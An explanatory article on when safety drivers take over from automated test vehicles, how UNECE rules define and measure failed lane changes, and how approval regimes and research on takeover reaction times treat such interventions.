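# Safety driver takeover in automated driving tests: when the driver must intervene and how certification treats it

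## The safety driver's role and the stages of vehicle approval

A safety driver is a trained person who supervises an automated vehicle during testing and takes control when it fails. Developers need safety drivers because they have to test unfinished driving software in real traffic before anyone can vouch for it. Approval law also covers people taking over from automated systems, but that person is usually an ordinary customer in a finished car, and mixing up the two roles causes a good deal of confusion.

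Suppose a test car is travelling at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a dual carriageway. Roadworks close that lane 300 metres ahead, and the left lane is free. The car should indicate and move left, but it stays in its lane at the same speed, without displaying a warning, until the safety driver takes the wheel and steers round the cones.

The car's error there was a failure in the dynamic driving task, even if its steering and brakes were in perfect order. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016, defines this task as the real-time work of driving, including steering, accelerating and braking, watching the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. The task includes choosing a lane but not a destination. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation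 (EU) 2026/481* (2026), which amends the EU's rules for driverless vehicles, lists deciding whether and when to change lanes among the "tactical" functions of driving.

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that can do the whole of this task for a sustained period. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the conditions it is meant to work in, such as road types, speeds, weather and visible lane markings. The ODD helps determine what the car should have done at the roadworks. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), from UNECE, the UN body that writes international vehicle rules, covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive by themselves on motorway-type roads. The regulation lists road construction among the "unplanned events" that require a transition demand, which is the system's request that the human resume driving. A car with such a system may be right to stay in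 its lane and call for the driver, while a car designed to handle roadworks should move left. The car in the example did neither, so it failed under either design.

If nobody responds to a transition demand, the system performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, bringing the vehicle to a safe stop by itself. Under Regulation 157, it may also do this after a severe failure. An override is a driver's input to the steering, brake or accelerator that takes priority over the system. UNECE defines it as happening while the system is still active, so a hand on the wheel does not necessarily switch the automation off. "Takeover" is a broader term for any change of control from system to human, whether the system starts it or, as at the cones, the human does.

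### The levels of automation

SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the work.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Stepping in when the system cannot go on | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
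| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Fallback user | Limited |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Only systems at Levels 3 to 5 count as ADS. The most important boundary for takeovers is between Levels 2 and 3, where the job of watching the road passes from the driver to the system.

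The levels are not a ranking, though people often read them as one. Level 4 shuttles have run on enclosed airport tracks for decades, and SAE International points out that a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is much harder to build. Levels also apply to features rather than cars, since one car may offer Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic jam function. The manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to what it designed the feature to do and what it expects of the user, and no set of tests can establish that level. The user's behaviour doesn't change it either, so someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 system is still its fallback user, despite failing in that role.

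### Three people in the same seat

The safety driver of a prototype, the user of an approved Level 3 car and the driver of a car with Level 2 assistance can have the same seat and pedals, but responsibility for noticing a driving error, such as the car failing to move left when it should, differs between the three cases.

With a prototype, the safety driver is responsible for noticing when to intervene. *Recommendations for a European Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Testing on Public Roads*, from the EU-funded project FAME, would require the "safety operator" to stay engaged at all times and look for problems that the vehicle might miss. The operator may order the automated driving system (ADS) to begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, or take over some or all of the driving. FAME bases this duty on the fact that nobody can guarantee how a system still in development will behave. Waiting for an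 alert would defeat the purpose, because the fault may be in the software that should issue it.

By contrast, the Level 3 user, whom SAE International calls the "fallback-ready user", need not supervise the system. The ADS monitors its own performance and must alert the user in time when intervention is needed. The user must remain receptive to these alerts. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having watched it. The duty also covers obvious mechanical trouble, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, whether or not an alert sounds.

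A failure to change lanes fits badly into this scheme. The car handles normally, without shaking or sounding an alarm, so a user who is looking elsewhere has no cue to act on. Under SAE International's division of roles, the system was responsible for detecting the closed lane and failed to do so. A court might not agree, since the standard describes its roles as technical rather than legal, and Regulation 157 leaves the rules on drivers' behaviour to other law.

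At Level 2, the human is driving throughout. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers "driver control assistance systems", makes the driver responsible at all times and requires permanent monitoring of both the road and the system. Some of these systems can start a lane change by themselves, but the driver is still responsible. UNECE acknowledges that the better the system works, the less closely people tend to supervise it. The regulation therefore requires the car to check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, though UNECE notes that these checks cannot directly detect a driver whose mind has wandered.

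Names add to the confusion. According to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026), EU member states may vote on 15 December 2026 on Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", now called "Tesla Assisted Driving". "Full Self-Driving" suggests Level 5, but "Supervised" describes Level 2. The word "fallback" is also confusing, because it is used both for a professional test driver who must watch constantly and for a customer who need not watch at all. SAE International's guidance on prototype automated vehicles, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), calls the safety driver an "in-vehicle fallback test driver", and its *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026) uses the same vocabulary.

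Under J3016, a feature that its maker designs for Level 4 remains Level 4 during testing, however closely a safety driver supervises it. The standard explicitly rules out classifying the prototype as Level 2 because a human is supervising. If supervision determined the level, every early prototype would count as driver assistance, and the guidance for test drivers, which excludes Levels 1 and 2, would apply to none of them.

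### From simulation to sale

A developer will normally test the blocked lane first in simulation, where it can easily vary the distance, traffic and weather, and a crash hurts nobody. It then tests a real car on a closed track with cones. After that, the prototype goes onto public roads under a permit, with a safety driver. Approval tests follow, and then the car goes on sale. In practice, a software change can send the team back to simulation at any point.

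FAME recommends a process for moving tests from track to road. The applicant first submits a description of the tests, the training programme for the safety drivers, and analyses of hazards and cybersecurity threats. A "safety validator", which may be the national approval authority, an independent technical service or even the applicant, then assesses the risk. If the risk is high, for instance because the prototype has no steering wheel or has heavily modified brakes, the validator asks for evidence from a proving ground. The tests there must show that emergency overrides work, that the car can control its speed and direction, and that it can stop itself safely after a simulated failure such as lost communications. The vehicles themselves are then inspected before the permit is issued. The recommendations don't bind any country, but they are right to have overrides checked before road testing,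 because a safety driver is of little use if the steering wheel doesn't override the automated system.

The developer tests on public roads to find faults, and the approval process includes further public-road tests to check the finished product. Regulation 157 has one annex of track tests and another of public-road tests. A takeover on the same stretch of road can therefore be a routine engineering finding during development and part of an official assessment during approval.

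### Type approval, self-certification and permission to test

In Europe and many other markets, a manufacturer needs type approval before it can sell vehicles. An authority certifies that a type of vehicle, system or part meets the rules, and the certificate then covers every vehicle built to that type. For a lane keeping system under Regulation 157, the manufacturer submits an application with documents describing the design and gives a representative vehicle to a technical service, which conducts the tests. If the type meets the requirements, the authority must grant approval. The vehicle then carries a mark with the number of the approving country, plus the letters "LC" if the system can change lanes.

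The UN regulations rest on a 1958 agreement under which participating countries recognise one another's approvals. Regulation 157 has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The EU has its own approval system for whole vehicles, which draws on many of the UN regulations and adds rules for driverless vehicles. Since 2022 those rules have allowed certain driverless types in small series of up to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission began lifting that cap in March 2026, first for automated valet parking, where the car drives at 30 km/h at most.

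A broader UN regulation is pending. In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle forum had approved global rules for automated driving systems, with safety to be shown through simulation, track testing and real-world trials. According to the article, the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But in its formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object to the type-approval regulation, No. 185. That regulation therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, and it will not enter into force at all if more than a fifth of the parties object.

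The United States instead uses self-certification, under which the manufacturer declares that its vehicles meet the federal safety standards and no authority issues a certificate before sale. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, can test vehicles afterwards, investigate defects and require recalls. There is therefore no federal approval test in which an examiner decides whether a takeover means a fail. The UN forum has a parallel text that suits such countries better, because they can adopt its technical content without an approval procedure. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes its main requirements: a safety management system, virtual, track and real-world testing, a documented safety case (the manufacturer's structured argument that the system is safe), and monitoring after sale.

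An approval certifies that a finished vehicle type meets the rules, so it does not cover testing an unfinished prototype. A test permit allows an unproven system on the road under conditions that compensate for what is not yet known about it. Reich (2024), in *Pre-Type Approval ADS Testing*, presented draft EU guidelines that list the usual conditions: a risk assessment, insurance, a defined area, named responsible persons and "permanent human supervision", which the safety driver provides.

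According to the draft guidelines, the approval regulations call for demonstrations on public roads but provide no legal basis for holding them. Even an official approval test may therefore need a separate permit from a national, regional or local authority. Only a few EU countries have specific rules for such testing, while the rest rely on exemptions, and a developer who wants to test in several countries has to apply in each. EU approval law also allows a manufacturer to apply for individual approval of a prototype it built for a specific road test programme (EUR-Lex, 2024), but this approval is optional and doesn't replace the national permits.

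Automated vehicles often reach road testing before they can be sold. Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*, reported that Volkswagen had started Level 3 tests in the city of Hefei and was aiming for deliveries in 2027. Swedish law allows self-driving cars on the road only for testing, according to the think tank Timbro's report *Vem är det som kör, egentligen?* (roughly, "Who is driving, really?"). In the United States, the states control testing. Lockridge (2026), in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules*, reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had begun to permit tests of heavy automated trucks while the Teamsters union sued over the regulations.

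### What a takeover can mean

A takeover, for example at roadworks, can be a safety measure during a test, evidence that the system failed, or a function that the manufacturer is asking an authority to approve.

When the prototype's safety driver steers around the cones, the safety measure has worked. But the intervention is also evidence against the ADS, which should have changed lanes or requested help. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the car might have moved left a second later, but the driver's rescue doesn't count as a successful lane change by the ADS.

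Now suppose that the car is a Level 3 model in its approval test, and that its design calls for the human to deal with roadworks. The car detects the closure and issues a transition demand in good time, and the driver takes the wheel and steers left. The takeover is the function being tested, and it counts in the system's favour. If the driver had needed to make the same steering movement without a demand, it would have counted against the system. Because the driver's movements can look identical in both cases, the test record has to show who started the takeover, whether a demand came first, and what the design required of the car at that spot.

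## What counts as a failed lane change

A tester has to decide before the run whether the car should change lanes, because two people who watch the same car stop behind a row of cones can easily disagree afterwards about whether the stop was cautious or the car was stuck.

In approval tests under UNECE Regulation 157, the approval authority chooses the parameters of each run, such as the car's speed and the type of obstacle, and records them so that others can repeat it. The pass and fail criteria come only from the regulation's technical requirements. A developer testing a prototype can likewise describe the situation, look up what the design and the rules require there, and then write down the expected behaviour before driving.

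The expected behaviour depends on what the manufacturer has declared the car can do. UNECE separates "regular" lane changes from those made during a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is meant to stop the car somewhere safe. Under Regulation 157, a lane keeping system that operates above 60 km/h must be capable of the second kind, but regular lane changes are optional. At the roadworks, the tester should therefore expect a move to the left only if the manufacturer has declared that the car can make regular lane changes.

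These rules apply only to lane keeping systems. The pending Regulation 185 has a much wider scope, from cars and heavy lorries to quadricycles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A developer of a driverless taxi can use the numbers in Regulation 157, but should present them in the test plan as its own choice.

### The lane change procedure

UNECE uses "lane change procedure" for the whole sequence from indicator on to indicator off. It has six operations, in a fixed order:

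1. The system switches on the direction indicator.
2. It suspends lane keeping, which would otherwise hold the car between the lines.
3. The car moves sideways towards the edge of its lane.
4. The car crosses into the next lane.
5. The system resumes lane keeping in the new lane.
6. It switches off the indicator.

The fourth operation is the lane change manoeuvre. It starts when the front tyre nearest the line crosses the outside edge of the marking and ends when the rear wheels have fully crossed the marking.

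A car that indicates for eight seconds, drifts towards the line and then settles back has begun the lane change procedure but not the manoeuvre. If the tester writes only "lane change failed", an engineer can't tell this car, which probably detected the cones, from one that never indicated and may not have detected them. The distinction between procedure and manoeuvre also affects the gap calculation, because UNECE counts the other driver's reaction time from the start of the manoeuvre.

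A car can reach the correct lane and still fail the lane change. It should move across in one continuous movement and aim to keep the added sideways acceleration to 1 m/s² or less. If it slows down while moving into a regular lane, it may not normally brake harder than 2 m/s². If the lane change leaves the vehicle behind with too little headway, the car must wait at least two seconds before braking harder, unless it has to avoid a collision or meet another requirement. A car that gets past the cones by squeezing in and then immediately brakes has therefore failed.

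The lane change rules arrived with the 01 series of amendments, in force since January 2023, and have been amended since. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a listing of the amendments, shows that Supplement 1 changed the stored record of an "abortion" to refer to the manoeuvre rather than the procedure. A lane change abandoned before the car reaches the line may therefore leave no such entry. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises Supplement 4, which the UN forum adopted in June 2025, as allowing regular lane changes only on roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. The summaries of the four supplements mention no change to the gap requirements, but the United Nations treaty record lists further notices of amendments dated 19 January 2026. A test plan should name the series and supplement it relies on.

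### Starting a change and giving up on one

A regular lane change needs a reason, and UNECE gives three examples: the car cannot continue in its lane, it needs to change lanes to overtake something slower, or national traffic rules require the change. Where those rules tell drivers to keep right, a car that overtakes a lorry and then stays in the left lane for no reason may also have missed a lane change.

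The car also needs enough free space in the target lane, either already there or expected shortly. It may therefore start indicating before a gap opens, but it may not cross the line until it predicts that the space will stay empty throughout the manoeuvre. On a three-lane road, it must also check whether a vehicle in the far lane is about to move into the same space. If it cannot detect whether that vehicle is indicating, it generally has to wait unless it can determine from the vehicle's movement that their paths won't conflict. A safety driver who sees an empty middle lane in the mirror may not realise why the car is waiting.

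The system may change lanes only if no fault limits its ability to do so safely. If a rear sensor has failed, the system should stay in its lane at the cones and issue a transition demand immediately. It should also avoid starting a regular lane change if a transition demand is already expected partway through, since the driver would then have to take over mid-change.

Once the car has started to cross the lane line, it may abandon the change if the situation requires. It must then steer back into its original lane if traffic allows, and it must finish in a single lane. If a motorcycle accelerates into the gap when the test car has one wheel over the line, returning to the right-hand lane is correct, and the tester should treat the run as an abandoned change with a good reason. If the car turns back repeatedly with nothing nearby, something is wrong with its perception or planning.

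Two other movements can look like lane changes. When an obstacle blocks only part of the lane and a regular lane change isn't possible, the system may move partly into the next lane to get round it, and should then return. It may also swerve across the line in an emergency, when braking at less than 5 m/s² could no longer prevent a collision. But UNECE requires the system to aim to avoid such swerves when the danger was within its detection range before becoming imminent. A car that doesn't respond to clearly visible cones until the last moment and then swerves around them hasn't made the lane change the tester was looking for, even if it hits nothing.

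### How large a gap the car needs

Suppose the test car is travelling at speed *v* and is about to move into the left lane, where another vehicle is approaching at a speed higher by Δ*v*. The test car may make that driver brake, but the regulation limits how hard and how soon.

UNECE states the limit in words, using three constants. A is the hardest braking the lane change may require of the approaching driver. B is the time from the start of the manoeuvre until that driver starts to brake. C is the distance that must remain between the vehicles, expressed as the time the test car takes to cover it.

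The required gap follows in three steps. For B seconds the approaching driver doesn't brake, so the gap shrinks by Δ*v*·B. The driver then brakes at A until the speeds match, and in that time the gap shrinks by a further Δ*v*²/(2A). At that moment the vehicles are at their closest, and the distance left between them must be at least *v*·C. At the start of the manoeuvre, then:

gap = Δ*v*·B + Δ*v*²/(2A) + *v*·C

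If a test car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) and another vehicle is approaching at 130 km/h, Δ*v* is 8.3 m/s. For a regular lane change, A is 3.0 m/s² and C is 1.0 second. If B is 0.4 seconds, the three terms are 3.3, 11.6 and 27.8 metres, which total about 43 metres.

The delay B is 0.4 seconds only if the test car moved sideways within its own lane for at least a second before crossing the line, with the full width of the approaching vehicle in its sensors' view. Otherwise B rises to 1.4 seconds and the gap to about 51 metres. The extra second appears to allow for the approaching driver having had less chance to see the car moving across.

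During a minimal risk manoeuvre, the car may accept smaller gaps. A rises to 3.7 m/s². B can fall to zero if the car has been indicating for at least three seconds before it crosses the line. C is only 0.5 seconds for a move towards a slower lane or the hard shoulder.

| Lane change at 100 km/h, other vehicle at 130 km/h | A (m/s²) | B (s) | C (s) | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, after a second of visible sideways movement | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 43 m |
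| Regular, without it | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 51 m |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre, to a slower lane or hard shoulder, after full signalling | 3.7 | 0 | 0.5 | 23 m |
| Minimal risk manoeuvre, to any other lane, after full signalling | 3.7 | 0 | 1.0 | 37 m |

The system may be working properly if the car does not move into a 30-metre gap in normal driving but does so when stopping on the hard shoulder.

The required gap also grows as the test car slows down, so a car that brakes for the cones while waiting for an opening will need a larger one. With the same vehicle travelling at 130 km/h, A at 3.0 and B at 0.4, the test car needs about 60 metres at 80 km/h and about 87 metres at 60 km/h. These figures assume that the test car holds its speed during the change, but UNECE requires the system to account for its own acceleration or braking.

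If the vehicle behind is no faster than the test car, the gap between them at the start of the manoeuvre must be at least the distance the vehicle behind covers in one second, which is 28 metres at 100 km/h. In a minimal risk manoeuvre, 0.7 seconds is enough.

It is hard to establish that a lane is empty because the car's sensors cover only part of it. When the system detects no vehicle, it must assume that one is just beyond its rearward detection range and travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit, or at 160 km/h if that is lower. At 100 km/h on a road with a 130 km/h limit, the car needs a rearward range of about 81 metres. At 80 km/h on the same road it needs about 113 metres, or 60 metres if the limit is 100 km/h. Rain or dirt can shorten the actual range enough to rule out a lane change that the same car made earlier that day. Before calling the left lane free, the tester needs to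 know the speed limit and the car's rearward detection range at the time.

The formula gives the smallest acceptable gap, but the car shouldn't necessarily take a gap that small. UNECE wants the system to aim not to make anyone brake, particularly when the change isn't urgent, so a car that declines a 45-metre gap when overtaking a lorry has done nothing wrong. Even at the cones, missing a 45-metre gap that lasts half a second is little evidence of a failure. On a track, testers can most easily avoid this problem by not using borderline gaps when testing for missed changes. In one run, they can send a vehicle past well inside the minimum gap, so the car must wait. In another, they can leave the lane empty for much further back than the car needs to see.

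### Lane changes that the driver orders

In many cars with driver assistance, the driver requests a lane change by switching on the indicator, and the car does the steering. *UN Regulation No. 79* (2018), which covers steering equipment, calls this a Category C function. If the driver doesn't switch on the indicator and the car continues towards the cones, the lane change function hasn't failed, because the driver didn't request a lane change.

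Once the driver requests a lane change, the time limits are much stricter than in Regulation 157. The vehicle may begin moving sideways no sooner than one second after the request. The manoeuvre must start three to five seconds after the request, and a car or light van must complete it in less than five seconds. The whole crossing therefore ends within ten seconds of the request. A car at 80 km/h covers about 222 metres in that time.

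The system must cancel the procedure if, before the manoeuvre starts, it detects that the gap is too small, can no longer detect the lane markings, or exceeds the five-second limit. It must also cancel if the driver isn't holding the wheel when the manoeuvre is due to start. In each case, it must warn the driver with a visible signal plus a sound or vibration. A cancelled lane change can be a correct result if the warning is clear, but cancelling without a clear warning counts as a failure.

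Regulation 79 prints the gap formula, with the same constants as the 43-metre example, but several differences affect the result:

- It caps the approaching vehicle's speed at 130 km/h. If somebody is doing 160 km/h behind a test car at 100 km/h, the 2018 text still asks for 43 metres, whereas Regulation 157 asks for 81.
- It starts the manoeuvre when the tyre touches the inside edge of the marking. In Regulation 157 the manoeuvre starts at the outside edge, so the clock starts later by the time the tyre takes to cross the painted line.
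- It requires the sensors to detect vehicles at least 55 metres behind, and sets a minimum speed for lane changes from the declared range. By the regulation's formula, a car with the bare 55 metres needs to be doing about 85 km/h where the general speed limit is 130 km/h, or 72 km/h where it is 120 and the car is equipped to use that limit.

Because of the minimum speed, the car with 55-metre sensors could change lanes at 80 km/h at the roadworks in the country with the lower speed limit, but generally not in the country with the higher one. In the latter, it could still move in front of a vehicle it had detected within range if the gap was sufficient, because it would know that vehicle's speed and would not have to assume the worst case.

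Later amendments have loosened parts of this. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments* lists provisions for a "two-step" way to order a lane change and a tolerance factor for judging whether a gap is too small. A gap slightly smaller than the 2018 formula requires may therefore not count as a failure under the current rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs, further changes in force since September 2025 aligned Regulation 79 with the newer Regulation 171 on driver assistance.

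Using the indicator lever can also spoil a test. A deliberate press commands the lane change in a car with a Category C function, but makes the system issue a transition demand in a car approved under Regulation 157. A safety driver who uses the lever to prompt a car that is slow to change lanes may therefore end the behaviour being tested, and the run will no longer show whether the car would have moved by itself.

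### Four outcomes

A tester can sort most runs by asking whether the car needed to change lanes and whether it could do so safely. A change counts as needed only if it was also within the car's declared abilities and the car had a clear opportunity to make it.

| Outcome | At the roadworks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change needed and made | The left lane is clear, and the car indicates, moves over and settles in it | Pass, if the car also kept to the rules during the crossing |
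| Change needed and not made | The left lane is clear, and the car stays where it is | Failed lane change |
| Change unsafe and withheld | A vehicle is closing fast on the left, and the car waits or stops behind the cones | Pass |
| Change unsafe and attempted | A vehicle is closing fast on the left, and the car starts to cross in front of it | Failed lane change, with immediate danger |

The table does not cover a lane change that is safe but has no purpose. Such a change is still a fault in a car approved under Regulation 157, because a regular lane change needs a reason.

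In several of the track tests that UNECE prescribes, a vehicle beside or behind the test car makes a lane change impossible, and the car passes by staying in its lane. A developer who counts every completed lane change as a success and every change not made as a failure will reward software that pushes into gaps.

An unsafe attempt can also hurt somebody sooner than a missed change, because it puts the test car in another driver's path within a second or so. After a missed change, the car is still in its own lane and can brake. UNECE requires a lane keeping system to be able to stop before a blockage in its lane from any speed at which it operates. If the car stops smoothly, the missed change is a nuisance for the traffic behind and a fault for the engineers to fix, but the cones pose no immediate danger.

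The test record should therefore treat changing lanes and stopping as separate requirements. The car in the opening example missed the lane change, but whether it would have stopped in time depends on how much braking distance remained.

For a system with regular lane changes, the written expectation for that run might read: "The car approaches at 80 km/h with the left lane empty for at least 200 metres behind it. It indicates left, crosses in one movement and is fully in the left lane before the first cone. If it doesn't change lanes, it slows and stops behind the cones." In a second version, a vehicle would be closing on the left and the car would be expected to wait. The tester can compare either description with the recording, without relying on anyone's impression of how confident the car seemed.

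### Harder cases

When a lane ends, as on a slip road, the car must move over by a fixed point, even though there may be no object to brake for. If traffic leaves no room, stopping before the end is better than forcing its way in. But it is a poor place to stop, because by the formula a car moving at 20 km/h needs about 173 metres to pull out in front of a vehicle doing 130 km/h, unless it can accelerate quickly. A tester who finds the car stranded there should check the recording for earlier gaps. If the car passed up several good ones while it was still at speed, it failed then, even though it was right not to merge at the end.

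A missed exit is usually harmless by comparison. UNECE Regulation 157 treats a motorway exit as a planned event, known in advance, that requires a transition demand. The demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver doesn't respond. For such a system, a late or missing demand is the relevant failure. A car designed to follow a route by itself should get into the exit lane when it has a fair chance, so missing the exit on an empty road is a failed lane change. In dense traffic, continuing to the next exit may be right, and cutting across two lanes at the last moment would be far worse than arriving late.

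If the car stops astride the lane marking, the tester has to consider whether the stop was foreseeable when the change began, because a regular change may start only if the car is expected to finish it before coming to a standstill. If the queue ahead was already stationary, the car should have waited. If traffic stopped unexpectedly during the crossing, the car may have to stay across two lanes until it can complete the change or return to its original lane, which it should do at the next opportunity. UNECE also allows the car to stop on the line during a minimal risk manoeuvre if the hard shoulder is too narrow to hold it.

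An indicator left on after a good lane change is a smaller fault, but people behind may expect the car to move again. Regulation 157 requires the system to switch it off "in a timely manner" once lane keeping resumes, but doesn't specify a time limit in seconds. The 2018 United Nations text of Regulation 79 allows half a second, though a later amendment makes an exception when the driver has latched the lever. The tester should also check whether a second lane change was planned, because the indicator may stay on through consecutive lane changes.

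Prolonged hesitation is the hardest case to define because each refusal to change lanes may be defensible on its own. The car may indicate, creep towards the line, return and start again, or it may indicate for a minute without moving over. Regulation 157 requires the procedure to finish "without undue delay" but doesn't define the phrase. It also leaves the time between indicating and crossing the line to national traffic rules, which may differ between countries. In July 2026, the carmakers' and suppliers' associations OICA and CLEPA proposed that manufacturers explain how their systems identify each country's rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026).

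Regulators have struggled to agree even on how soon a lane change ordered by the driver must start. In 2021 AVERE, an electric vehicle association, proposed letting the manoeuvre start up to seven seconds after the procedure begins, instead of five. A car at 80 km/h covers 44 metres in those two extra seconds. GlobalAutoRegs records that the UK, Japan and the European Commission supported the idea, and that South Korea's expert would have preferred an even longer limit. The Netherlands and Norway opposed it, and the discussion passed to a task force.

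Regulators haven't defined undue delay, so a developer will have to choose a figure. One workable rule would count a lane change as missed if the left lane stays clear for five seconds, with a gap well above the minimum, and the car hasn't started to cross. Five seconds is a judgement borrowed from Regulation 79, and a team might reasonably prefer four or seven. The team should choose before the run, when nobody knows which figure would let the car pass the test.

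## How quickly a safety driver can take over

Trained test drivers in California took control about 0.8 seconds after an alarm, on average. That figure is of little use at the roadworks, where the car stays in its lane and no alarm sounds. A driver who has to notice the problem unaided may need about a second if the car veers sharply and several seconds if it drifts gently, and a failure to change lanes is even harder to notice.

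A takeover has four parts: noticing the problem, deciding what to do, moving hands or feet to the controls, and regaining stable control. At the cones, the driver must notice that the car isn't going to move left, check the mirror, choose between braking and steering, and take hold of the wheel. The driver then has to steer round the cones or stop without hitting anything. The parts can overlap, since people sometimes grab the wheel before they have decided where to steer.

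Researchers usually stop measuring takeover time before the driver has completed the manoeuvre. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviewed 100 articles and adopted a common definition, under which takeover time ends with the driver's first deliberate input. Studies generally take this to be more than two degrees of steering or 10% of brake pedal travel. At two degrees, the driver has barely begun to steer around an obstacle.

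Studies also measure takeover time from different starting points. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2020), a technical report on designing takeover experiments, distinguishes takeovers that the system requests from "mandatory" ones that the driver must start because the system has missed a hazard or shut down without warning. Timing starts at the alarm if the system requests the takeover. Otherwise it should start when the system fails, but that moment can be hard to identify.

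### When the car sounds an alarm

The best-known figures for trained drivers come from reports that companies testing in California had to file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2015. Only Google and Mercedes-Benz gave usable reaction times, because the other companies that reported them gave only upper limits such as "less than one second". The two companies recorded 652 takeovers after system failures, with a mean reaction time of 0.84 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.82 seconds.

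California defined reaction time as the time from the alert until the driver assumed manual control. It therefore includes the time taken to hear the alarm, decide and move, but not the time taken to notice a failure without an alert or to steady the car afterwards.

The standard deviation is almost as large as the mean of 0.84 seconds, and since no reaction time can be below zero, some takeovers must have been much slower than average. The paper gives no percentiles, but we can estimate them roughly by assuming that the times follow a lognormal curve, a skewed shape that often fits human response times. On that assumption, half of the responses took less than 0.6 seconds, one in 20 took more than 2.3 seconds, and one in 100 took more than 4 seconds. A planner who allowed only the mean would have allowed too little time in about one case in three.

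The two companies' averages were nearly identical, at 0.83 and 0.84 seconds, but averages vary more across the industry. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 analysis by Favarò and others of 1,143 takeovers at four manufacturers, whose means ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Newer figures of this kind are hard to find because California's reports included reaction times only from 2015 to 2017, according to *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021). There is also little early data on fast roads. Of the 652 takeovers that Dixit and colleagues analysed, 639 happened on streets and only 13 on highways, where the mean was 1.00 second.

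Ordinary drivers take longer to take over than safety drivers. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators. The studies yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

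The slowest of those averages came from an experiment that gave people a 60-second countdown. Drivers take longer when they have more time, so slow takeovers are partly a matter of choice. The mean takeover time was 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in non-urgent ones. Similarly, in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator study at 70 mph, drivers under no pressure took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds (Claims Journal, 2017).

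The coefficients that Zhang and colleagues published for their statistical model can be used to estimate the takeover time of somebody more like a safety driver. The model gives a mean of about 1.5 seconds for a person supervising a Level 2 system in an urgent situation, with an audible alarm and no other task. The mean is 1.8 seconds if the driver also has to consider other traffic, as when moving into the left lane. Without the alarm, the two figures rise to about 1.8 and 2.2 seconds, but drivers in the studies without an alarm had an event on the road to react to.

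Several effects in the meta-analysis are large enough to matter in a test plan. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds to takeover time on average. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. They took over 1.41 seconds sooner with a sound or vibration than with a purely visual signal, though this comparison rests on five or fewer studies. Similarly, in test-track experiments by the US regulator NHTSA, the most effective requests included a non-visual signal.

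Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis left out studies that required a hand on the wheel, so a safety driver whose hands are already there may well be faster than its averages. But the averages also exclude participants who never responded, which makes the results look better than they were. The mean and standard deviation of takeover time rose together, with a correlation of 0.82, so whatever slows the typical driver probably also widens the gap between typical and slow drivers.

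An alarm helps only if it comes early enough. In the real-vehicle tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars warned the driver an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving their lane. The average Californian test driver would have reacted too late to take over before the car left its lane. For planning purposes, a takeover after such a late alarm counts as unprompted.

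### When the driver has to notice

In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020), Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues studied failures in which the automation gives no alert. Twenty university staff and students supervised a simulated car as it drove round bends at 8 metres per second. In every trial, a steering fault made the car drift towards the edge of the road. Without intervention, the car would have left the road in 2.2 seconds with the sharpest faults and in nearly 20 seconds with the mildest.

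The drivers did not have a fixed reaction time. For every extra second that the fault allowed them, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond. If *T* is the time between the fault and leaving the road, the fitted model gives:

average response time = 0.64·*T* − 0.33 seconds

The response time was 1.1 seconds for the sharpest fault, 2.7 seconds when *T* was 4.7 seconds, and 4.2 seconds when *T* was 7.1 seconds. People responded later to a gentle drift because there was less to see, but they still had more time left when they took over.

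The drivers were also inconsistent. Differences between one driver's responses accounted for about 61% of the variation in the predicted safety margin, and differences between drivers for about 35%. A developer who picks the quickest drivers will therefore have to allow for their slow responses.

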